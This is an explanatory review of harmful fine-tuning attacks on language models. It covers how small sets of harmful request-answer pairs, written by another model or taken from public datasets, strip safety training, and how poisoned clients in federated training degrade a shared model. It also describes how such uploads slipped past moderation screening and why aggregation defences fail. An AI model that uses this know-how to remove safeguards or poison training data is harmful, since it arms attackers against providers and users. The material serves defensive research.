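# Using a Public Language Model to Produce Harmful Training Data: The Threat and How to Screen for It

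## Unaligned training data and why an attacker would want it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests. They do this with examples that pair requests for dangerous or illegal help with polite refusals. Anyone who can train the model further can instead use examples that fully answer such requests, and a model trained on them tends to stop refusing. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning. An attacker can take the examples from public datasets or have another language model write them. How much the attacker gains depends on what the attacker already had.

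### How examples teach a model to refuse or to comply

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows a strong model of this kind completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

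Instruction tuning turns such a model into an assistant. The developer collects instruction-response pairs, each made of a request and the answer the model should learn to give, and trains the model to produce the answers. Training needs a number to push down, the loss. For N pairs it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(response | request)

where p(response | request) is the probability that the model currently gives to that exact response after reading that request. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens of the response, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. A response to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each training step changes the model's parameters a little so that the average falls. The loss is the same as in the first stage of training, Lambert notes, except that developers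 usually leave the tokens of the request out of it. The model learns from the responses.

Nothing in the formula refers to harm. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper on refusal training, writes standard safety tuning as this same average, taken over harmful requests paired with safe responses. If someone keeps the requests and replaces the refusals with harmful answers, the same procedure makes the harmful answers more probable. The effect also extends to requests outside the training set. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, shows that as a model trained on one set of harmful pairs, its loss also fell on others it had never seen. Developers rely on the same generalisation when they hope that a limited set of refusals will cover requests they didn't anticipate.

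Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and it can involve only a small amount of safety data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training mix, made a model substantially safer, but too many made it refuse harmless requests that looked like harmful ones. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 1,800 ordinary pairs and 200 safety pairs.

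Part of the reason so little data suffices may be that refusals begin in the first few words of a response. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tested a safety-trained model on 800 adversarial queries and found that 478 of its 480 refusals began within the first five tokens. If refusal training mostly changes how answers begin, undoing it requires only a small change. This explanation is plausible but not settled.

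Three kinds of pair matter in what follows. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, supply the names:

- Normal data: an ordinary request with a helpful answer, such as a request for a pancake recipe and the recipe.
- Aligned data: a harmful request with a safe answer, such as a request for help stealing a neighbour's car and a refusal.
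- Unaligned data: a harmful request with a harmful answer, such as the same request about the car and an answer that helps.

Unaligned data resembles both aligned and normal data, which makes it harder to screen for. It contains the same requests as aligned data, so a filter that checks only the requests cannot distinguish an attack from a safety dataset. Its answers are similar in style to those in normal data, since both teach the model to respond directly and in detail. According to Ye and colleagues, this similarity is why a model trained on unaligned data is hard to identify by comparing its parameters with those of models trained on normal data.

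### Where the data can enter

The easiest model to train on such data is an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. The attacker can download it and train it on private hardware without oversight. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well open models withstand such changes, points out that the developer of an open-weight model has no way to enforce a defence during or after someone else's fine-tuning. Any protection must therefore be in the model when it is released, or act before the fine-tuning, on the data or on the model that writes it.

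With a hosted fine-tuning service, the positions are nearly reversed. Customers upload data, and the provider trains and runs the model. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses only the data, while the provider sets the training method, may filter or alter the upload, and controls deployment. The provider can therefore inspect the pairs before training, test the model afterwards, and monitor what it produces in use.

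In a shared training project, several contributors help produce one model. The clearest example is federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on private data and sends the updated copy to a coordinator, who averages it with the others. Keeping the data private makes this arrangement attractive, but it also prevents the coordinator from seeing the training pairs.

The last route is through public datasets, and an attacker who uses it may never need access to a model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that organisations often gather instruction data from crowdworkers and open communities, and that vetting this data is difficult. Someone who slips unaligned pairs into a popular collection can affect every model later trained on it. Attackers can also use these collections as a source of data.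 Li and colleagues' classification of attackers' access has no separate entry for shared training, but it adds the distribution of adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour when a user loads them. An adapter contains the result of training rather than the data, so screening pairs offers no protection against it.

### What the attacker needs, and what the attacker gains

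For the threat to work as described, four things have to be true.

1. The attacker has a willing generator, meaning a model that will write harmful answers, or else a usable corpus of them.
2. The attacker can train a target model, or can get data into someone else's training.
3. There is enough data, and it is good enough, to change the target's behaviour without wrecking the target.
4. The trained target gives the attacker something that the generator does not already provide.

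Researchers who publish threat models usually state the first two outright. Ye and colleagues, for instance, assume the attacker has public unaligned data or an off-the-shelf model to write it. What the attacker gains gets much less attention and deserves more. If a public model answers harmful requests well enough to fill a training set with good answers, the attacker could simply ask that model. Generating thousands of pairs and training a second model on them would be a waste of effort if the result was roughly what the attacker started with. As far as I can tell, there are three reasons an attacker might still do this, and they differ in how much they require of the data.

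The target may be more capable than the generator. This works only if the training pairs teach willingness to comply and the target already has the relevant knowledge, and there is fair evidence for this. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested five sizes of one open-weight model family before and after removing the safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Scores on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge barely changed, staying at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. This suggests that data from a generator with little knowledge could still remove the safeguards of a target with much more, and that the potential harm increases with the target's size.

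However, the fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in the larger models. An attacker whose generator writes vague or wrong answers risks teaching the target to do the same.

An attacker may choose a target model because other people use it. This attacker isn't seeking answers, so it hardly matters that the generator already gives harmful ones. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who trains a hosted model on harmful data, draws harmful answers from it and then holds the provider responsible because the answers came from the provider's servers. An attacker who poisons a shared project or a public dataset is also trying to affect its other users. The survey treats accidents as more common than malice, with customers uploading harmful pairs that they never noticed or could not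 filter out. These customers need not gain anything from the harmful data, but the provider still has to catch it.

The target may also be cheaper to run than the generator. To save money overall, the attacker has to save more on the answers than it costs to make the data and train the model. This is more likely when the attacker wants many answers and the target is small, but small models know less, as the 55% and 85% figures above show. An attacker with a few difficult questions would do better to stay with the generator.

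The first and last assumptions are also in tension. As public models become more capable and comply with more harmful requests, unaligned data gets easier to produce, but an attacker who only wants answers has less reason to train a model. The attackers who still have a reason are those with access to a stronger target model and those who want to tamper with someone else's model.

### How studies measure harm

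Most measures of harm capture a model's compliance (whether it will answer a request) much better than its ability (whether the answer is any good).

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, which researchers often compute by searching answers for stock phrases of apology. This search misses refusals in unusual wording and counts any answer without a stock phrase as compliance, including nonsense and answers to a different question. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for evaluating such measures, counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person who made it.

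Harmfulness classifiers assess a text's content instead of searching for phrases. Some are models trained for this, and others are general models given written instructions for judging, often with a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Many fine-tuning studies report a harmful score, the share of a model's answers that a classifier flags. Yang and colleagues tested how well nearly 20 measures ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, and the best scored 0.823 out of 1. Model judges tended to overrate the harmfulness of answers that agreed to help but offered nothing useful, even when instructed to count such answers as harmless. Older measures of word overlap did better, but they need a reference answer. The benchmark supplies one, but there usually isn't one for a new request.

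Studies differ on how far model judges can be trusted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports much better results on a more ordinary mix of answers. Its judge agreed with humans on unsafe compliance at a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers, though most of those were safe. The counts work out to 14 answers that both judges flagged and 12 that only one did.

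These results are compatible because judges do well on clear cases and poorly on borderline or distorted ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are also less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced harms. A fine-tuned target's answers may differ in style from those its judge has processed before, so it is worth paying people to check a sample of them.

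Even a perfect judge of compliance would not show whether a model is able to give harmful help that works. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to help, whether or not its instructions would work. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack purely to maximise the harm score, one model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%, so the model looked dangerous but had lost much of the ability that would have made it so. Their main results therefore count only attacks after which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on that test.

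Separate tests of ability can also miss problems. Multiple-choice questions did not reveal the drop in written quality that Dombrowski and colleagues found with trivia. To combine compliance and ability in one score, they multiply the compliance rate by accuracy on the knowledge test. At 95% compliance, a model with 55% accuracy would score about 0.52, and one with 85% accuracy would score about 0.81. The score is a rough guide because the knowledge questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on the dangerous requests it agrees to answer. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk.

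## Early fine-tuning attacks with a few harmful examples, and their 2026 retest

An attacker with a model that will generate harmful data still needs enough of it, of good enough quality, to change the target model. Two studies from October 2023 showed that a very small amount can be enough. Both took chat models trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 or fewer pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. The models then answered most of the harmful requests in a test. One study used language models to write the pairs, and the other took them from an existing dataset. The target models are long out of date, but later work keeps finding the same pattern in newer ones.

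### Pairs written by models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, wanted to show how cheaply an attacker could build the data. They used one language model to write questions under each heading in a provider's list of forbidden uses, and another that would answer them to write the answers. This produced over 23,000 pairs, from which they drew varied training sets of 50 to 2,000. They used models because human writers are expensive and because model-written text is more predictable, which they expected to make it easier to train on without damaging the target model's abilities. They read through the set of 100 pairs to make sure the answers were meaningful, and tidied the grammar.

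The researchers attacked eight open-weight chat models from five organisations. Each model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it on 100 pairs took about an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories they had kept out of the training data. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. After fine-tuning, every model answered at least 98%. Two human raters scored the answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and put 76% of them in the highest of five levels of harm and 18% in the next.

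The models' general ability barely changed on average. Across six tests covering abilities such as factual knowledge, mathematics and common sense, no model's mean score fell by more than about one point, and four of the eight models' means rose. Some scores on individual tests changed more. One model fell from 27.2 to 20.8 on a reasoning test, but gains on other tests made up for it. Yang and colleagues also found that usefulness, which they measured with a test of truthfulness, declined as the number of harmful pairs grew, so more data is not always better for the attacker.

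Yang and colleagues compared each target only with its own original version, not with the model that wrote the answers, so the study does not show whether an attacker would gain anything.

### Existing pairs and a hosted service

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used existing harmful examples instead of generating them with a language model. They took 10, 50 or 100 examples from a public collection of conversations in which testers had tried to get harmful answers from a model. They used these to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is open-weight, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could train by uploading a file. OpenAI controlled nearly everything about the GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning except the data.

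The test had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, which the researchers based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, which requires carrying out the request in full. People also scored 400 answers, and their judgments of whether an answer was harmful agreed with GPT-4's at a kappa of 0.79.

The smallest hosted run used 10 examples, cost less than $0.20, and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The table compares these results with those for the one model on which Yang and colleagues varied the number of pairs. A dash marks a size that the researchers did not report.

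| Harmful pairs | Llama 2 13B (Yang and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | – | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 93.0% | 80.3% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | – | – |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | – | – |

The first column counts any answer that complied with the request, while the other two count only answers with the top score, so their lower figures do not show that the second attack was weaker. In each column, most of the change comes with the first few dozen pairs.

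GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Results on a handful of legal tasks were mixed. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about legal causation dropped from 70.9% to 59.8%, but the model did better on tasks requiring a written answer, such as supplying a citation. Dombrowski and colleagues found roughly the reverse pattern with multiple-choice and trivia questions, so it is hard to predict which abilities a particular run will damage.

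As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of their uploads triggered OpenAI's moderation of training data. They also ran the 100 harmful examples through three existing moderation tools, of which the best flagged 27 answers and the worst 17. The tools missed so many partly because they look for toxic or explicit language, which instructions for fraud may not contain. GPT-4, when given the usage policy, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score, so a better screen was possible at the time. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the failure applies to the checks of 2023, not those that services run today.

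They tried mixing safe examples into the customer's data, a remedy that a hosted service could impose. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

Filtering out harmful content also cannot fully protect a model's refusals, because ordinary data can weaken them too. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of harmless instructions, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The starting figure differs from the one above because the researchers used a different system prompt.) For Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. These increases are much smaller than those caused by unaligned data, but customers can cause them unintentionally.

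*Shadow Alignment* tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters for lack of hardware. Another group soon undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, according to the review of early studies in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI.

### Switching off refusal without teaching new knowledge

Developers had trained Llama 2 on around 100,000 safety examples, by Yang and colleagues' count, and 100 unaligned pairs were enough to undo the effect. Qi and colleagues infer that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. On this view, now the leading one, the model learned the harmful material during its initial training on a vast body of text. Safety training then taught it to withhold that material, and the unaligned pairs teach it to stop withholding it.

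The small size of the dataset makes this plausible. The answers in *Shadow Alignment* averaged about 170 words, so 100 of them total about 17,000 words, far too few to teach a model about all the subjects it later answered questions on. The training categories also included legal, financial and health advice, with questions as mild as how to treat chronic pain. A model can learn from such an example that it should answer, but it learns hardly anything about crime.

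The targets also answered questions about hate speech and malware, although they had been trained on neither category. All the training pairs were in English, yet the share of test questions that Llama 2 13B answered rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. The categories overlap somewhat, since one of the example questions under physical harm is about a cyberattack, but that overlap could not explain the result for hate speech or the change across languages.

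Stronger evidence comes from removing refusals without any training. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful pairs and, separately, edited the same models' parameters to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing. The edit gave the models no answers to learn from, but like fine-tuning, it sharply raised compliance and left scores on the test of biological knowledge about the same. The knowledge must therefore have been in the models already. The edit also did little harm to the quality of answers to trivia questions, which fine-tuning had lowered, so that loss of quality seems to be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than of losing the refusals.

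Studies of models' internal activity support the same conclusion. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its representation of harmfulness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested 138 models after training on harmless data. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the original models' internal activity at the end of a request, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. It still told harmful requests from harmless ones with at least 97.7% accuracy, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer begins, however, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation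 between harmful and harmless requests, so the distinction has less influence on what they write.

A third paper may explain why training on one kind of harm affects others. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, researchers deleted selected parameters and found that harmful output depends on a compact set shared across different types of harm. If so, training on pairs about fraud could change the same parameters that the model uses to produce malware.

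This evidence applies to small datasets and models that already contain the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning on a large dataset written by experts might add new knowledge, a possibility that OpenAI has tested directly. Removing refusals would achieve little if the developer had kept the dangerous material out of the model's original training. The raters in *Shadow Alignment* judged only how harmful the answers were, and did not test whether the instructions in them worked.

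### TamperBench and the defences of 2026

The 2023 studies each used one or two training methods and a few models, mostly from a single generation. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare many models under many kinds of tampering, using the same tests throughout. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Sixteen are ordinary releases: eight base models and eight versions trained further as assistants. The other five are variants of Llama 3 8B that researchers had hardened against misuse.

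The benchmark has nine methods of tampering. Six train the model on harmful data and differ in how much of the model they change and in the language or framing of the examples. Two train it on harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last manipulates the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters.

Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of training settings on each model for eight of the nine methods. The other method was too expensive to repeat that many times. They scored each result for harm with StrongREJECT, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model and method, they report the highest harm score among the runs that stayed within the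 90% ability limit. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable test of ability here, because when its score fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

At least one attack succeeded on each of the 21 models, with a harm score above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective elaborate method averaged 0.84 across the models, only slightly more than plain fine-tuning on harmful pairs, which averaged 0.81 or 0.82.

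The scores also fit the idea that the data changes how often a model refuses more than it changes the model's knowledge. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of the time and the largest 10%. The smallest model's average harm score was lower, at 0.76 against 0.84, because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

TamperBench's main attacks use 1,350 examples, while the early studies used 100 or fewer, so it does not strictly repeat the 2023 experiments. It does include some smaller runs, and in one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best attacks with 3,000 harmful examples scored only slightly higher (about 0.7) than the best with 64 (about 0.63). Researchers who design defences still treat tiny datasets as a serious test. For example, *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune models without losing their refusals,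 uses 10 harmful examples for its main attack.

None of the defences in TamperBench withstood full-strength attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, came closest. The version its developers published had a worst-case harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. But even before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from about 45% without the defence, and only 24% when the researchers stopped penalising it for ignoring the answer format. TAR's measured protection also depends on the judge. With a second automatic judge, its average harm score under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, a much wider gap.

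Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. The remaining four defences made almost no difference on the two assistant models. Poor settings may explain some of these results, since the researchers used the defaults from the original papers. Ordinary training on the data used for CTRL did similar damage to ability, so the method itself may not have caused the drop.

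Better settings helped against a weaker attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster, a defence that trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less, reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Against the full-strength attack, both defences left scores of 0.82 or higher on every model, whatever the settings. Such a defence could help when a few harmful pairs slip into a customer's data by accident, but it would do little to stop someone who downloads a model and trains it only on harmful pairs.

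TamperBench covers only safeguards that work by refusal. Hossain and colleagues did not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. Fine-tuning on a small set of pairs should have the least effect on those models.

### Larger models

The benchmark is also limited in the model sizes it covers. Above 8 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues report only preliminary runs on two undefended models. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3 32B reached a harm score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in its family. These results do not suggest that larger models are more resistant, but because neither model was defended, it remains unknown whether the defences would work better, or reduce ability less, at that scale.

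The largest model in TamperBench has 70 billion parameters, but Dombrowski and colleagues' 51 pairs also removed the refusals of a Llama 3 model with 405 billion. Some current open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Forkast, 40 times as many as the largest model in TamperBench. It also uses a different design, a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token.

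A few dozen pairs would probably weaken the refusals of such a model too, since no results so far suggest that larger models need more data. But Dombrowski and colleagues could not fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter model with their standard toolkit on a server with eight high-end processors, and had to write separate code for a compressed version. Hardware and engineering are likely to be a bigger obstacle than data for an attacker who wants to alter the largest open models.

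## An attack on federated training with model-written data

In the 2023 studies, the attacker supplied all the fine-tuning data, but a member of a shared project supplies only part of it, and the other members' data may counteract the attack. Ye and colleagues tested whether a few hostile members could still make a shared model answer harmful requests. They compared attacks that used unaligned data from a public dataset with attacks that used data written by an off-the-shelf model.

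### How federated training works

Researchers call the participants in federated learning clients and the coordinator the server. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy for a short time on its own examples.
3. Each client sends the changed parameters back, but keeps the examples.
4. The server averages the copies into a new shared model and starts the next round.

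Clients with more data count for more in the average. If client k has N_k examples and its trained copy has parameters θ_k, then

θ_new = Σ p_k θ_k, where p_k = N_k / Σ N_i

and both sums run over the clients in that round. Three clients with 500 examples each would have a weight of one third. If a parameter ended at 0.2 in two of their copies and at 0.8 in the third, its new value would be 0.4.

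In federated training of language models, clients usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train only a small adapter, so they need to exchange only the adapter. One common type of adapter is about 0.6% of the size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024).

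The term "federated learning" is used for two different arrangements. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes one with thousands to billions of phones or other devices, where the server picks a small fraction of them each round. Google's keyboard app learns to predict the next word this way. The other has at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. The difference affects how many attackers it is reasonable to expect.

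### Ten clients, three of them hostile

Ye and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no refusal training, for 100 rounds across ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven clients were honest and held real conversations between people and chatbots. These came from the public collection LMSYS-Chat in one set of runs and from a similar collection, WildChat, in another.

The three hostile clients held only unaligned data. In one version, the data came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset in which people had marked each request-answer pair as safe or unsafe. In the other, an off-the-shelf model wrote the requests and then the answers. The hostile clients otherwise followed the same training procedure as the other clients.

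The server drew three clients at random each round. The chance of drawing no attacker was

(7/10) × (6/9) × (5/8) ≈ 0.29

so about 71% of rounds included at least one. Attackers outnumbered honest clients in about 18% of rounds, since 22 of the 120 possible groups of three contain two or three attackers. Averaged over all rounds, the attackers had 30% of the weight.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each finished model the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. MD-Judge, a harmfulness classifier built on a language model, then labelled the answers, and the safety score is the percentage it labelled safe. The researchers measured helpfulness with the first turn of MT-Bench.

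| Hostile clients' data | Safety, LMSYS-Chat | Safety, WildChat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile clients | 66.15 | 43.27 | 4.19 | 4.75 |
| Public | 25.96 | 12.31 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Generated | 11.35 | 5.78 | 4.19 | 4.40 |

Helpfulness hardly changed, so someone who tested the model only on ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack. However, the design has a weakness, because the model was unsafe even without attackers. In the first row, MD-Judge counted a third of the answers as unsafe when the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat, and more than half when it came from WildChat. The attack made the model much worse, but that is easier than making a safe model unsafe.

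### Generated data against public data

Generated data did more damage than public data in both columns, and two other measures of safety showed the same result. Ye and colleagues also repeated the attack with data from two other generators. Data from all three sharply lowered the safety score, and the generator from the main experiment lowered it only slightly more than the others. An attacker would therefore not depend on one particular model. An attacker could also run any of the three on their own hardware, where no provider could notice them producing such data.

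Ye and colleagues' main argument for generating data is that public datasets are finite. That limit matters little here, because the three attackers needed only 1,500 pairs in total, which a public dataset easily provided. Any advantage of generated data at this scale must come from the content of the pairs.

A follow-up gives mixed support for such an advantage. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with data from the same sources. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and 30% of clients hostile, Llama's MD-Judge score was 14.81 after the attack with public data and 12.31 after the attack with generated data, a much smaller gap than in the original study. Qwen's scores were 44.23 and 31.35.

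Tao and colleagues also varied the honest data and the share of attackers, for 16 comparisons in all. Generated data led to the lower MD-Judge score in 13 of them, but to the lower score on the simpler search for stock refusal phrases in only 8. The generated pairs may therefore make the answers a model gives more clearly harmful without making it refuse less often. Perhaps a model writes fuller harmful answers than people find when they label a mixed collection. But the comparison uses only one dataset of each kind, so the difference could be particular to these two.

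The safer conclusion is that generated data is at least a good substitute for public data. Removing harmful datasets from public view would not stop an attacker who has a language model that generates such data on request.

### Why the usual defences failed

Researchers had expected hostile clients long before anyone used federated training for language models. Their main defense was robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of client updates with a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. An update is the difference between the model a client receives and the one it sends back. Ye and colleagues tested six such rules.

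Two of them, the median and the trimmed mean, treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the most extreme values before averaging the rest. Krum keeps the updates closest to the others. DnC finds the main direction in which the updates differ and removes those furthest along it. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, because they may be working together. Residual gives less weight to values far from a line fitted through the group.

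None of the rules helped much. With LMSYS-Chat and public harmful data, the six safety scores ranged from 23.65 to 27.88, compared with 25.96 for the plain average. With generated data, they ranged from 9.62 to 16.73, compared with 11.35. The paper's summary puts the largest improvement at 4 percentage points, but Krum gained 5.4 points on MD-Judge in one case, and DnC gained 15 on the phrase search in another. Still, no rule made the model nearly as safe as the one trained without attackers.

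Ye and colleagues explain that these rules were designed to catch classic attacks in which, for example, hostile clients train an image classifier to label cats as dogs. Honest clients label cats correctly, so the two groups push the same parameters in opposite directions and the attackers stand out. Unaligned data causes much less conflict, they argue, because it trains the model in the same direct, detailed style of answering as the honest clients' data.

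To check this, the researchers used a mixture of five datasets, three honest and two harmful, and assigned two clients to each. They compared the directions of the clients' updates in the last round. The hostile clients' updates did not form a visible group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

Part of the failure may come from the small number of clients in each round. Under the condition Shejwalkar and colleagues give, Multi-Krum, a close relative of Krum, needs at least six updates to cope with one attacker, but Ye and colleagues' server received three per round. Attackers were the majority in 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on the majority could have helped in those.

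Li, Ngai and colleagues removed this problem by having all 15 clients, three of them hostile, take part in every round. They trained Phi-3.5 Mini, a small chat model that already refused nearly all harmful requests. The honest clients all held medical exam questions, all held mathematics problems, or were split evenly between the two. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that the final model answered harmfully. ClippedClustering is a newer rule that shrinks large updates, sorts the updates into two groups by similarity and keeps the larger group.

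| Aggregation rule | Medicine only | Mathematics only | Both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The median failed in every setting, although honest clients were always in the majority. DnC and ClippedClustering worked almost perfectly when all the honest data was medical, so hostile updates are sometimes easy to find. But both rules failed when the honest clients had data on different subjects, presumably because the honest updates then differed from one another about as much as they differed from the hostile ones. This is a serious limitation, because federated training is often meant to combine data that differs between clients.

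Tao and colleagues challenge the idea that the updates look alike. They trained a simple linear classifier on updates that they had produced themselves and labelled as honest or hostile, rather than searching for outliers. The classifier uses only the adapter's changes to the first layer of the model. In the runs on Llama with 30% hostile clients, the best version caught every hostile update and flagged no honest ones. When the server used the classifier's output to set the clients' weights, the safety score with public data rose from 14.81 to 77.12, about the same as without an attack. For Qwen it rose from 44.23 to 96.92.

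Both findings can be true, because two sets of updates can look similar overall and still differ consistently in a few respects that a classifier can learn from labelled examples. Timing may also matter, since Tao and colleagues found that two of their three versions became less precise as training went on, and Ye and colleagues made their comparison in the last round.

But the classifier needs favourable conditions. The server must know roughly what hostile data looks like, and Tao and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on different examples from the same collections. All clients must start from the same random adapter values, and a classifier built for one base model may not work on another. The best version also relies on each client to train a second adapter just for inspection, which a hostile client has no reason to do honestly. The two versions without this requirement did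 worse on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat and public data, scoring 58.46 and 56.73, while the older DnC scored 67.12.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Ye and colleagues' own defence repairs the model after federated training ends, without trying to find the attackers. The server fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of its own, mixing aligned data to teach refusal with normal data to keep the model helpful. The researchers tried three sources of examples: an existing dataset, an outside model that writes both kinds of data, and the damaged model, reminded to answer harmful requests safely. The table shows the MD-Judge scores after each repair.

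| Source of repair data | LMSYS-Chat, public attack data | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack data | WildChat, public attack data | WildChat, generated attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Existing dataset | 44.23 | 34.32 | 17.50 | 13.27 |
| Outside model | 84.23 | 83.08 | 82.12 | 72.50 |
| Damaged model itself | 72.88 | 72.69 | 57.69 | 62.12 |

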